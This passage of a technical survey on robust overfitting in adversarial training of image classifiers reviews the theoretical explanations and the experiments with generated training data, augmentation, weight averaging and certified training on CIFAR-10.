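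Robey and colleagues did not use the full AutoAttack to compare training methods, and an earlier result also gives a reason to test BETA-trained networks with it. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tried a related change, replacing cross-entropy in the training attack with a loss based on the margin between classes. The resulting networks looked robust against a 40-step margin attack but lost more accuracy under a stronger set of attacks than networks trained with a cross-entropy attack. That experiment didn't use BETA's separate search for each wrong class, so the problem may not carry over to BETA. The 2025 thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* repeats the original claim about BETA, but Robey wrote it, so it isn't independent confirmation.

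## Proofs in simplified models

Researchers have proved that, in simplified models, adversarial training can leave a large gap between robust training error and robust test error. That gap alone isn't robust overfitting, in which robust test error falls and then rises during training. Researchers have not proved that this must happen in a network like those used in the experiments.

| Setting | What the proof establishes | Does it show a rise during training? |
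|---|---|---|
| Convex loss | An upper limit on the train–test gap, which grows with the radius and the number of steps | No |
| Regression with noisy labels | A minimum train–test gap once the model fits the noise | No |
| Linear models without label noise | A penalized model is more robust than one that fits all its training data | Only in simulations |
| Two-layer network on artificial data | Training ends with almost no robust training error and a robust test error of about 50% or more | No |
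| Infinitely wide network | Very long adversarial training ends with the same predictions as standard training | Only if the network was more robust earlier |

### How much one training example matters

Uniform stability measures how much a trained model can change when someone replaces a single training example. Let S and S′ be two training sets that differ in one example, and let A(S) be the model that results from training on S. Training is uniformly stable with constant s if, for every such pair and every input z,

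$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(A(S); z) - h(A(S'); z)\big] \le s$$

Here h is the loss under attack, and the average is over the random choices made in training. If this holds, the expected train–test gap in loss is at most s. This is because replacing a training image with a new one turns the old image into a test image, since the model no longer trains on it, and changes the expected loss on the old image by at most s.

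Adversarial training is harder to keep stable because its loss is less smooth. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight θ, the input and the target are both 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Without an attack, the gradient passes smoothly through zero at θ = 1. Now suppose an attacker can change the input by up to 0.1. If θ is slightly above 1, the best attack raises the input to 1.1, and the gradient is about 0.11. If θ is slightly below 1, the best attack lowers the input to 0.9, and the gradient is about −0.09. A tiny change in the weight can therefore change the gradient by about 0.2, twice the attack radius.

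Xiao and colleagues use a general form of this result:

$$\|\nabla h(\theta_1) - \nabla h(\theta_2)\| \le L_\theta\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2L_z\,\varepsilon$$

L_θ and L_z bound how fast the gradient of the ordinary loss changes with the weights and the input, respectively. The last term remains even when the two sets of weights are almost identical, because the attack can jump from one side of the permitted region to the other, a distance of 2ε.

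This term builds up during training. Consider two training runs on S and S′ that make the same random choices. If the loss is smooth and convex and the learning rate α is small enough, a step on an example that both sets contain never moves the two sets of weights further apart. Only steps on the replaced example do, and these are about one in n, where n is the number of training examples. With the adversarial loss, every step can add up to 2αL_zε to the distance. After T steps, the train–test gap is at most

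$$2L\Big(L_z\,\varepsilon + \frac{L}{n}\Big)\,\alpha T$$

where L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. More training data shrinks the second term but not the first. At a radius of zero, only the second term is left, which is the known limit for standard training.

### Why a growing upper bound does not prove a rise

Xiao and colleagues add this limit to a limit on the training error that remains after T steps, which falls as training continues. The total falls and then rises, and they offer the rise as a possible explanation of robust overfitting. But an upper limit can rise while the error stays the same. If the true gap is 0.2 after both 100 and 1,000 steps, limits of 0.3 and 3.0 at those steps are both correct. The limit for standard training also grows with every step, yet long standard training usually does little harm.

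Under the usual learning-rate schedule, the limit tracks robust test error poorly. When the rate varies, αT becomes the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If we count epochs instead of steps, the first 100 at 0.1 add 10 to the sum, the next 50 at 0.01 add 0.5, and the last 50 at 0.001 add 0.05. About 95% of the limit therefore builds up before the first rate cut, while robust test error is mostly falling. A thousand epochs at 0.1 would make the limit more than nine times larger than under the usual schedule, but Wang and colleagues found that robust accuracy stayed roughly level in such a run.

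Xiao and colleagues prove that averaging the weights over all of training halves their upper bound on the gap, but in Stutz and colleagues' experiments, a running average removed much less than half of the rise in robust error.

The paper also proves a lower bound, which is better evidence. For some convex losses that satisfy the same smoothness condition, the distance between the two sets of weights grows at least in proportion to ε√T. However, these losses are constructed for the proof and need not resemble the loss of any real network. The result also concerns only the distance between weights, and networks with very different weights can make the same predictions.

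Xiao and colleagues compared these rates with their runs at a fixed learning rate of 0.01. At a radius of 2/255, robust test accuracy declined roughly in proportion to the number of steps T, and at larger radii the decline was closer to √T. Both rates fall within the range the theory allows, but the theory doesn't predict which rate applies at which radius.

The assumption furthest from practice is that the loss is convex in the weights, which is false for neural networks. A separate theorem covers non-convex losses, but it requires the learning rate to shrink in proportion to 1/t at step t, so it doesn't cover runs at a fixed rate. A direct test of the instability explanation would be to train pairs of networks with the same random choices on datasets that differ in one image. If the networks did not end up further apart at larger radii, instability would be a poor explanation of robust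 overfitting.

*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) extends the convex result to several learners, each with its own data. Each learner takes an adversarial training step, then averages its weights with its neighbours' weights. For K learners with N examples each, the limit has the same form, with KN in place of n. Sharing weights therefore reduces the ordinary term but not the term that comes from the attack.

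The paper's simulations used ten learners with ten examples each, running logistic regression on 200-dimensional inputs. The robust train–test gap grew with the radius and with the number of steps. The gap was smaller when all the learners were connected than when they were isolated. The paper's limit doesn't predict this difference because it ignores the connections. The simulations also used data with 10% of the labels flipped, so part of the gap may come from fitting wrong labels.

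### Noise and the law of robustness

According to the law of robustness, a model with too few parameters can fit noisy training data only with a steep function, whose output changes a lot when the input changes a little. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects this law to the robust train–test gap.

They consider regression with squared loss and label noise of variance σ². No model can have an expected loss below σ² on new data, with or without an attack. If the output changes by at most L per unit change in the input, an attack of radius ε can change it by at most Lε. This limits the robust training loss and gives a minimum gap:

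$$\text{robust train–test gap} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \Big(\sqrt{\text{clean training loss}} + L\varepsilon\Big)^2$$

Suppose σ² is 0.25, L is 1 and ε is 0.1. The minimum gap is zero when the clean training loss is 0.16, and it grows to 0.16 when the loss falls to 0.04. But the lower limit on robust test loss is 0.25 in both cases, so the result allows the gap to widen without any rise in test loss.

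The minimum gap also changes with the attack radius in the wrong direction to explain robust overfitting. In the second case, it would be 0.21 with no attack, compared with 0.16 with one, whereas measured robust overfitting becomes more severe as the radius grows to 8/255. These findings are compatible because the actual gap can be far above the minimum, but the result explains the effect of noise rather than the added effect of the attack.

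For arbitrary data, under the law, L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so n^(1/d) is about 1.004, and the number of images has almost no effect on the required steepness unless images vary in far fewer than 3,072 dimensions. More and colleagues derive a second bound for models with a small robust loss, which does depend on the radius.

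The least realistic assumption, at least for a carefully labelled dataset, is that the labels themselves contain substantial noise and the model fits it. If σ² is zero, the minimum gap disappears. Someone could test the result by training on the same images with different amounts of label noise and checking whether the gap ever falls below the minimum. Even if the result holds, it can't fully explain robust overfitting, which can occur without any noise.

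### Linear models without noise

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) proves this for linear models with more input dimensions than training examples. In the paper's regression problem, the inputs are random and the correct output depends on only one direction in the input space. The attacker may move the input only at right angles to that direction, so an attack never changes the correct output.

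They compare two models, both trained without attacks. One fits every training example exactly, using the smallest possible weights. The other is a ridge model, which has a penalty λ on the squared weights and therefore fits the data less closely. Let p be the squared error in the weight along the true direction, and q the squared size of the weights in all other directions. The standard error is p + q, and the robust error is

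$$p + (1+\varepsilon^2)\,q + \sqrt{\tfrac{8\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\,q\,(p+q)}$$

The attack makes q more costly because the attacker can use any weight on an irrelevant direction. These values, calculated from their formulas, are for twice as many dimensions as training examples and an attack radius of 0.4:

| | Exact fit | Ridge, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Error along the true direction, p | 0.25 | 0.36 |
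| Weight on irrelevant directions, q | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Standard error | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Robust error | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The ridge penalty raises the standard error and slightly lowers the robust error. In linear regression this penalty acts much like early stopping, so the exact fit resembles a model trained for too long.

They also study classification with adversarial training, where robust overfitting has a different cause. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs and predicts the positive class if this score is above zero. An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training on the logistic loss keeps increasing the smallest margin even after the classifier resists every attack on its training data.

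A small example shows how this can reduce robustness. Each input has two numbers, and the class depends only on whether the first is positive. The training inputs are (1, 0) and (0.2, 1), both in the positive class, and the attack radius is 0.1.

| Score | Lowest score on (1, 0) under attack | Lowest score on (0.2, 1) under attack | Lowest score on a new input, (0.15, 0), under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
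| First number only | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 (correct) |
| First number + 0.8 × second number | 0.82 | 0.82 | −0.03 (wrong) |

Both classifiers have zero robust training error. The second classifier's smallest margin on the training inputs, divided by the length of its weights, is 0.64, which is the largest possible, compared with 0.10 for the first. It achieves this by putting weight on an accidental property of the second training input. The new input lacks this property, but the attacker can still exploit the weight on it. Without an attack, the second classifier gets the new input right.

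With many dimensions, almost every training input has accidental properties of its own. A classifier that maximizes the smallest margin has to put weight on all of them. A strong ridge penalty instead favours a large average margin, and these properties mostly cancel out in the average. Donhauser and colleagues present this explanation as a conjecture and support it with simulations. They prove exact formulas for the standard and robust errors as the numbers of dimensions and examples grow together. Evaluated numerically, the formulas give lower robust error with the penalty.

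They show robust error rising during training only in simulations, and leave a proof to future work. When they trained a classifier without a penalty on 1,000 examples of 8,000 dimensions each, stopping early gave a much lower robust error than training to the end. They also found a benefit from early stopping in small neural networks that distinguished handwritten 1s from 3s, after removing questionable images from the data.

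These simulations also tested the label-noise explanation. At a radius of 0.1, ordinary attacks moved about 8% of the training inputs across the true boundary, which made their labels wrong. Donhauser and colleagues repeated the training with attacks that could not cross the boundary, and robust overfitting was about as severe. Robust overfitting can therefore occur without wrong labels, at least in linear models.

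Adding enough wrong labels even lowered robust error, though not as much as the best ridge penalty did. With that many wrong labels, no classifier could fit all the training data under attack, so training couldn't reach the maximum-margin solution.

The data is the least realistic part of this model, since a single linear direction determines the class and everything else is random. In the classification simulation, standard error was higher at the end of training than with early stopping, whereas in measurements on CIFAR-10 it fell slightly after the best checkpoint.

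Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derives exact equations for the robust error of linear models at each step of stochastic gradient descent. Robust overfitting doesn't occur in this analysis because each step uses a new example, so there is no fixed training set to overfit.

In this model, no constant learning rate guarantees that adversarial least-squares training always moves closer to the best weights, although standard least squares without noise does have such a rate. The one-weight example above suggests that the guarantee fails because a step of fixed size can overshoot, since the gradient on a single attacked data point can be 0.11 or −0.09 even next to the best weight. A temporary rise in robust error in this model would therefore come from the learning rate.

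### How many parameters robustness needs

Another explanation is that memorizing the training images takes far fewer parameters than learning to be robust on all images. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, compare three kinds of classifier, where D is the number of input dimensions and N the number of training examples:

| Classifier | Parameters |
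|---|---|
| Accurate on unaltered inputs only | A polynomial in D, by assumption |
| Also resists attacks on its training examples | At most about ND more |
| Resists attacks on new inputs | Exponential in D in the worst case |

The second classifier is easy to build from one that is accurate on unaltered inputs, by placing a ball with the attack radius around each training example. Inside a ball, the new classifier predicts that example's label, and everywhere else it keeps the original prediction. Examples from different classes are more than two radii apart, so balls with different labels never overlap. An attacker can't change the prediction for a training example without leaving its ball, but new inputs are as vulnerable as before. Each ball takes roughly D parameters, because the network has to compute the distance from its centre.

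On CIFAR-10, ND is about 154 million, whereas a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. The comparison is rough because the theorem omits constants and logarithmic factors. Real networks evidently need fewer weights to memorize attacked images than this construction uses, which is consistent with the theorem because it gives only an upper limit on the number needed.

The exponential requirement applies to some possible dataset, and the largest assumption in applying the theorem to practice is that photographs are similarly difficult. People can usually classify the attacked photographs, which suggests that a robust classifier for them need not be impossibly large. The number of parameters also can't by itself explain why robust test error rises during training, because it is the same at a network's best and final checkpoints. The network was large enough for the lower robust error it had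 earlier.

The theory predicts that some networks will be large enough to classify unaltered images but too small to memorize attacked ones. Li and Li found this on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Their smaller networks learned to classify the digits with standard training, but with adversarial training they predicted the same class for every image. A network twelve times the base size reached 99.3% robust training accuracy.

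In one study on CIFAR-10, making a 34-layer Wide ResNet up to ten times wider raised robust training accuracy from 64.2% to 99.6%. The robust train–test gap in the study also eventually shrank as the networks grew. Such modest increases in size would be unlikely to help if robustness on these images required an exponential number of parameters.

### What a two-layer network memorizes

Li and Li also prove what adversarial training does in one artificial problem. Each input consists of several patches. One patch contains a signal that identifies the class, like a cat's whiskers, and the others contain random noise, like the background. The attacker can change only the signal, but can remove almost all of it. The network has two layers, and its activation function raises positive values to a power q.

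Training goes through three phases:

1. The network learns the signal well enough to classify unaltered inputs.
2. Learning of the signal almost stops, because the attacked inputs contain too little of it to have much influence on the weights.
3. The network reduces the remaining loss by memorizing the noise in each training input, which the attacker can't change.

Suppose the signal has a strength of 10, the attack reduces it to 0.5, and q is 3. The network cubes the signal, so the attack reduces its contribution by a factor of 20³, or 8,000, while the noise contributes as much as before. Using the noise therefore becomes the easiest way to fit attacked training inputs, although it doesn't help with new ones. At the end of training, standard test error and robust training error are close to zero, but robust test error is at least about 50%.

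The theorem describes only the end of training. It proves a large gap, but it doesn't prove that robust test error rose during training.

Even a single linear filter that measures the signal would classify every attacked input correctly, because the noise has no component along the signal. The network fails because of how it learns, not because it is too small, so this explanation differs from the one based on parameter counts.

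The accompanying simulation is less convincing. Its signal strength and attack radius were both 10, so the attacker could erase the signal completely. No classifier could then be reliably robust on new inputs, however it was trained. The network's robust accuracy was 17.5% on test inputs, compared with 100% on the training inputs.

The least realistic assumption is that the attacker can't change the noise, since a real ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel, including the background. The theory could also be tested on real images. If an overfitted network resists attacks on its training images by memorizing their backgrounds, replacing the backgrounds should remove most of that resistance but have much less effect at the best checkpoint.

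### Very wide networks

A full explanation must also explain why a network loses robustness it already had. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, criticize an earlier account by Li and Li for not doing so, and propose their own. They use the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In standard training, this kernel stays fixed as the layers become infinitely wide, so one can write down the network's predictions at any point in training.

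Fu and Wang extend this to adversarial training with squared loss. For training inputs X with labels y, the average prediction over random starting weights is

$$\mathbb{E}[f_t(x)] = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\Big(I - e^{-\Theta(X,X)\,\Xi(t)}\Big)\,y$$

Θ is the kernel and Ξ(t) is a diagonal matrix with entries for each training image. In standard training, every entry on the diagonal equals the training time t. In adversarial training, the entries for image i are

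$$\Xi_i(t) = \int_0^t \exp\big(k_i\,\eta_i(\tau)\,S\big)\,d\tau$$

where k_i is the network's sensitivity to changes in the image, η_i is the strength of the attack and S is how long the attack runs. The exponential is greater than 1, so an attack has the same effect as more training time on that image.

Suppose there is one training image, its kernel value is 1, and the attack triples the effective training time. At time 1, the remaining error on the unaltered image is e^−1, or 37%, in standard training and e^−3, or 5%, in adversarial training. By time 10, both are below 0.01%. With many images, the attack changes which ones the network fits first, but the network eventually fits them all and the differences between standard and adversarial training disappear.

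Fu and Wang prove that, if the attacks are small enough, adversarial training ends with exactly the same predictions as standard training, which they call degeneration. If the network was more robust than a standard one partway through training, it must have lost that extra robustness by the end, and early stopping would preserve it. But they don't prove that the network ever becomes more robust.

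Fu and Wang's simplified model differs from practice mainly because its attack has no fixed radius. They control the attack's strength through η instead, because the boundary of a fixed region makes the equations hard to solve. The attack moves an image by an amount proportional to the network's remaining error on it. An image that the network fits perfectly is therefore not attacked, and late adversarial training becomes almost the same as standard training. In practice, PGD with a radius of 8/255 can still alter such an image, so training continues to push the network to be robust.

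They tuned the entries of the matrix Ξ directly to reduce the loss on attacked held-out images, using 12,000 CIFAR-10 images in total. At an attack radius of 4/255, this raised the robust accuracy of an infinitely wide three-layer fully connected network from 9.9% to 27.4%. The matrix can therefore make a network more robust, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary adversarial training produces similar entries.

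The prediction that long adversarial training ends at the standard solution doesn't fit the available measurements well. At 8/255, an ordinary adversarially trained three-layer network had a robust accuracy of 26.9%, compared with 2.8% for the infinitely wide network without adversarial training. Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network still had a robust accuracy of 48.6% after 200 epochs. These networks might lose the rest of their robustness with much more training, since the theorem concerns unlimited time. However, Dong, Liu and Shang saw robust test error fall for a second time at around 1,000 epochs, whereas degeneration would make it rise.

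## Experiments with more training data

With enough extra training images, robust test error almost stops rising during training. In CIFAR-10 experiments with a Wide ResNet, 500,000 extra images closed a nine-point gap between the best and final checkpoints and raised the best robust accuracy by about eight points. A generative model trained only on the original 50,000 images can supply the extra images. However, even the longest of these runs was too short to show whether the extra images prevent overfitting or only delay it.

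### Half a million unlabelled photographs

Rice and colleagues added 500,000 photographs from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection to the CIFAR-10 training set. The photographs had no CIFAR-10 labels, so a non-robust classifier assigned them labels, known as pseudo-labels. Half of each training batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the new photographs, which doubled the computation per epoch.

When trained with extra photographs, a ResNet-18 had a lowest robust test error of 40.2%, compared with 46.7% without them. But its mean robust test error over the last five epochs was 47.1%, 6.9 points higher than its lowest, which looks like robust overfitting.

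Rice and colleagues attribute the gap to variance instead. Robust test error varied by almost ten points even after the training error had levelled off, but the smoothed curve was fairly flat. The standard deviation over the last five epochs was 4.3 points. Noise of that size would typically put the minimum about 12 points below the mean, which is more than enough to produce the gap. The same noise could also hide a real rise of a few points.

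The swings were much larger than the sampling error, so they came from changes in the network between epochs. Choosing a good checkpoint therefore still mattered, even if there was no robust overfitting.

Rebuffi and colleagues ran a cleaner version of this test on a 28-layer Wide ResNet. With 500,000 pseudo-labelled photographs, robust test accuracy no longer fell after the learning-rate cut, and averaging the weights raised it further. The photographs came from a collection that its creators withdrew after people found offensive images in it.

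### Augmentation and weight averaging

Augmentation makes the training data more varied without adding new photographs. In 2020, adding cutout or mixup had given almost no improvement over early stopping alone. Rebuffi and colleagues got a better result, mainly by testing a running average of the network's weights. They also trained with TRADES for 400 epochs and tried CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another.

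The experiments compared these methods with the usual augmentation, which pads each image by four pixels on every side and then randomly crops it back to its original size.

| Augmentation | Best robust accuracy without averaging | Fall after the learning-rate cut without averaging | Effect of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding and cropping | Baseline | Yes | Small gain, but accuracy still falls slowly |
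| Cutout | About the same | Yes | Small gain |
| Mixup | Lower | No | Accuracy rises during training and overtakes the baseline |
| CutMix | About the same | No | Accuracy rises during training and ends highest |

Without averaging, no augmentation improved the best checkpoint, which agrees with the 2020 results. Averaging alone didn't prevent the fall in robust accuracy, while CutMix alone prevented it but didn't raise the peak. Together, they raised robust accuracy by 3.1 points over the averaged baseline under a strong set of attacks. Mixup with averaging gained only 0.9 points. The best CutMix network reached 60.1%, compared with a previous record of 57.1% without extra data.

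Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by comparing weight averaging to a vote among recent checkpoints, which works best when the checkpoints are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose three networks each classify 60% of attacked images correctly, with independent mistakes. A majority vote is then correct on 65% of images. If overfitting lowers the second network's accuracy to 55% and the third's to 50%, the vote is correct on only 57.5%, which is worse than the first network alone. Real checkpoints make many of the same mistakes, so the benefit is smaller than in this example, but it still depends on accuracy staying level.

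### How a generator can add useful images

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) argues that extra training images must be new but still resemble real ones to be useful. Augmented images usually stay too close to the originals. A good generative model, even one trained only on CIFAR-10, can combine what it has learned into images that aren't in the training set.

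Their method has three steps:

1. Train a generator and an ordinary classifier on the original training images.
2. Generate new images and label them with the classifier.
3. Adversarially train a new network on a mixture of original and generated images.

The classifier in the second step only labels unattacked images, which is much easier than classifying attacked ones. It was correct on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 test images. The new network is then trained to resist attacks on a million generated images as well as the 50,000 originals.

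Gowal and colleagues prove that, for a network of unlimited capacity, training on generated images can be as good as training on real ones under three conditions. The classifier must label every realistic image correctly, the generator must never produce an image that already acts as an attack on the classifier, and the generator must have some chance of producing every kind of realistic image. For a network of limited capacity, the generator must also produce each kind of image about as often as it occurs in reality.

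No real generator or classifier meets these conditions exactly, but the method still helps when their errors are quite large. A 28-layer Wide ResNet reached a robust accuracy of about 54.4% without generated images, 58.2% with generated images and a classifier that was correct on only 74.5% of test images, and 60.7% with the better classifier.

To check whether the generated images were new, Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 from each generator. For each image, they found the most similar one among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. Ideally, a third of these matches would come from each group. The table gives the results in percent, along with the robust accuracy after training with a million images from each generator.

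| Source of images | Nearest neighbour in training set | Nearest in test set | Nearest among generated images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup, for comparison | 90.3 | 3.9 | 5.8 | – |
| Gaussian fit to each class | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.7 | 55.4 |
| VDVAE | 12.0 | 12.1 | 75.9 | 55.5 |
| BigGAN | 15.0 | 14.8 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 58.2 |
| DDPM | 29.3 | 29.2 | 41.5 | 60.7 |

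DDPM is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. Its images came closest to the ideal, and training on them produced the most robust network. Mixup's images were nearly always closest to a training image, which may explain why mixup helps so little. Even the Gaussian fit, which produces only blurry shapes, raised robust accuracy by about one percentage point.

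A poor generator can also cause a failure that resembles overfitting. When Gowal and colleagues trained only on BigGAN images, robust accuracy was 43.3% on CIFAR-10 test images but 51.6 points higher on new BigGAN images. With DDPM images, the difference was only 5.7 points. The network hadn't seen the new BigGAN images before, so it can't have memorized them. BigGAN's images are probably less varied and easier to classify than photographs.

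Adding a million DDPM-generated images raised the robust accuracy of a 70-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 57.1% to 63.6%. With 100 million images and five times as many epochs, it reached 66.1%. A ResNet-18 trained on the 100 million images reached 58.5%, slightly better than the much larger network without generated data. The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet, where five million generated images raised robust accuracy from 44.4% to 45.3%. This might be because ImageNet already has far more training images than CIFAR-10.

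### How many generated images are enough

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model, and measured the best–final gap for different amounts of generated data. They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet with TRADES and weight averaging for 400 epochs. In runs with generated data, each epoch used 15,000 original images and 35,000 generated ones, regardless of how many generated images were available.

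The table gives AutoAttack accuracies in percent. The second column gives the average number of times each generated image appeared during the whole run, calculated from the number of images per epoch.

| Generated images | Appearances per generated image | Best epoch | Best accuracy | Last accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 6.86 |
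| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | −0.15 |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 395 | 64.05 | 64.05 | 0.00 |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 396 | 64.19 | 64.28 | −0.09 |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 399 | 64.27 | 64.16 | 0.11 |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.02 |

The gap shrinks steadily and disappears at about 500,000 generated images. A gap can be slightly negative because the researchers chose the best checkpoint with PGD on held-out images, not with AutoAttack on the test set. When they repeated the training five times with a million generated images, the standard deviation was 0.12 points, so the remaining gaps are about the size of random variation. Accuracy still rises slightly, by 1.7 points, between 500,000 and 50 million images.

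Without generated images, the training loss approaches zero, and Wang, Pang and colleagues put the final gap between training and test robust accuracy at nearly 60 points. That must be a loose estimate, because final robust test accuracy was 46.5% under their 40-step PGD attack, so the gap could not exceed 53.5 points even if the network resisted every attack on its training images. As they added generated images, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose.

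With 20 million generated images, longer training improves robustness again. In separate runs with larger batches, final AutoAttack accuracy rose from 63.8% after 400 epochs to 65.6% after 800, 67.1% after 1,600 and 67.3% after 2,400. The best and last checkpoints differed by at most 0.3 points. Without generated data, the 800-epoch run peaked at epoch 88 and ended 8.6 points below that peak.

The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. FID, the usual measure of quality, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better. When Wang, Pang and colleagues used five diffusion steps per image, the FID was 35.5 and the network reached 57.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. With 20 steps, the FID was 1.8 and accuracy was 63.4%. Both networks were trained with a million generated images, so the 5.6-point difference comes from image quality alone.

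Their largest network, a 70-layer Wide ResNet trained on 50 million generated images for 2,000 epochs, reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.3% on unaltered images. In 2023, this was the best result on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at this radius, ahead of networks trained with extra photographs. They report only one robust accuracy for this network, so the evidence that the gap between best and final robust accuracy disappears comes from the smaller network.

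### Why augmentation adds little to generated data

Augmentation helps much less when generated images have already removed robust overfitting. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an early version of their work combining both approaches, reports 63.6% with DDPM images and 64.2% with CutMix added. This is a gain of 0.6 points from CutMix, compared with 2.9 points without generated images. Part of the 0.6-point gain may come from longer training, because the network with CutMix appears to have trained for twice as many epochs.

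Wang, Pang and colleagues found no gain from more elaborate augmentations when training with a million EDM-generated images. Padding, cropping and horizontal flips gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 63.4%, while five more elaborate augmentations gave between 62.8% and 63.3%. One of the five was IDBH, which Li and Spratling designed for adversarial training in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). Wang, Pang and colleagues describe IDBH as the best of these augmentations when no extra data is available, but with generated data it reached only 63.2%.

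The benefit of augmentation may depend on how researchers implement it. Augmentation and generated data may also solve the same problem. If augmentation helps mainly by keeping accuracy steady while the weights are averaged, it adds little once extra images do this.

### Certified training

Generated data also helps certified training, in which researchers can prove that no permitted attack will change the network's answer on a given image. One way to make this proof possible is to limit how fast the network's scores can change. Suppose each class score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the correct class leads by 0.4. An attacker has to move the image by at least 0.2 to close the lead, because over that distance the correct score can fall by 0.2 while another rises by 0.2. If attacks may move the image by at most 0.1, none of them can change the answer.

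Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, trained networks with four certified methods, using the EDM images from Wang, Pang and colleagues. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly even under attack. With the largest networks and longest training they tried, the generated images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.9 to 5.3 points, depending on the method.

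The largest gain came from SortNet, a network designed for ℓ∞ certificates, when trained without dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Adding generated images raised its certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255 from 36.5% to 41.8%. But SortNet with dropout had already reached 39.7% without them, so the improvement over the best earlier version was only about two points.

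Methods with a large train–test gap on unaltered images gained the most from generated data. Removing dropout from SortNet raised this gap from 4.2 to 12.9 points and lowered certified accuracy when the network was trained only on the original images. With generated images, the network was slightly better without dropout. Generated data mostly closed the train–test gap for all four methods, and it made little difference whether Altstidl and colleagues used one, five or ten million images.

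However, certified training didn't suffer from robust overfitting, which generated data fixes in ordinary adversarial training. The difference between the best and last checkpoints was always below 0.5 points, even without generated images. Extra data can therefore improve robustness even when there is no robust overfitting to prevent. This suggests that part of its benefit in ordinary adversarial training also comes from something else.

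### What the extra robustness costs

CutMix and weight averaging need little extra computation per epoch. Generated data needs none if each epoch uses the same total number of images, as in the experiments by Wang, Pang and colleagues. Most of the extra computation with generated data goes into creating the images and into the longer training that they make worthwhile.

The table's cost estimates use their reported times on Nvidia A100 graphics processors and exclude training the diffusion model. The first three rows are for the 28-layer Wide ResNet, and the last is for the 70-layer one.

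| Run | Training, GPU-hours | Generating images, GPU-hours | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated images, stopped at epoch 86 | 20 | 0 | 54.6% |
| 20 million images, 400 epochs | 92 | 175 | 63.8% |
| 20 million images, 2,400 epochs | 552 | 175 | 67.3% |
| 50 million images, 2,000 epochs, larger network | 2,648 | 437 | 70.7% |

The first row slightly understates the compute needed, because someone has to train past epoch 86 to know that accuracy has peaked. Even so, the first nine points of extra accuracy took about 250 GPU-hours, and the last three and a half took more than 2,300. Using fewer images would reduce the compute further, since a million gave almost the same accuracy as 20 million after 400 epochs.

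Gowal and colleagues used 32 Google TPU v3 cores, on which 400 epochs took 22 minutes for a ResNet-18, 2.5 hours for the 28-layer Wide ResNet and 6 hours for the 70-layer one. These times aren't directly comparable with the GPU figures because the hardware differs.

### Whether more data only delays overfitting

The best epoch came later as Wang, Pang and colleagues added generated images, moving from epoch 91 with none to epoch 365 with 200,000. This is expected if extra data only delays overfitting, because each image appears less often and the network needs more epochs to memorize them all.

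The number of times each image appeared before accuracy peaked fits this idea fairly well. Without generated data, accuracy peaked after each original image had appeared about 91 times. With 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 generated images, it peaked after each generated image had appeared about 120, 96 and 64 times, respectively. The position in the learning-rate schedule seems to matter less, since doubling the length of the run without generated data moved the peak only from epoch 86 to epoch 88.

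By this measure, none of the runs with 500,000 or more generated images lasted long enough to show overfitting. In the 2,400-epoch run with 20 million generated images, each one appeared only about five times. Showing each image even 64 times would take about 32,000 epochs.

Generated data appears to do more than delay robust overfitting. In the 2,400-epoch run, the original images made up a fifth of every batch, so the network saw each of them about 480 times. That is more often than in the 400-epoch run without generated data, which lost almost ten points after its peak. Repeating the original images is not enough to cause robust overfitting when most of the other images are new. Perhaps the details that help the network fit one photograph conflict with what it needs to fit millions of others.

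Preventing overfitting explains only part of the benefit of extra data. Early stopping also prevents overfitting, but it leaves robust accuracy at about 54%, roughly ten points below the result with 20 million generated images after 400 epochs. The network must therefore also learn something from the generated images that it doesn't learn from the originals.

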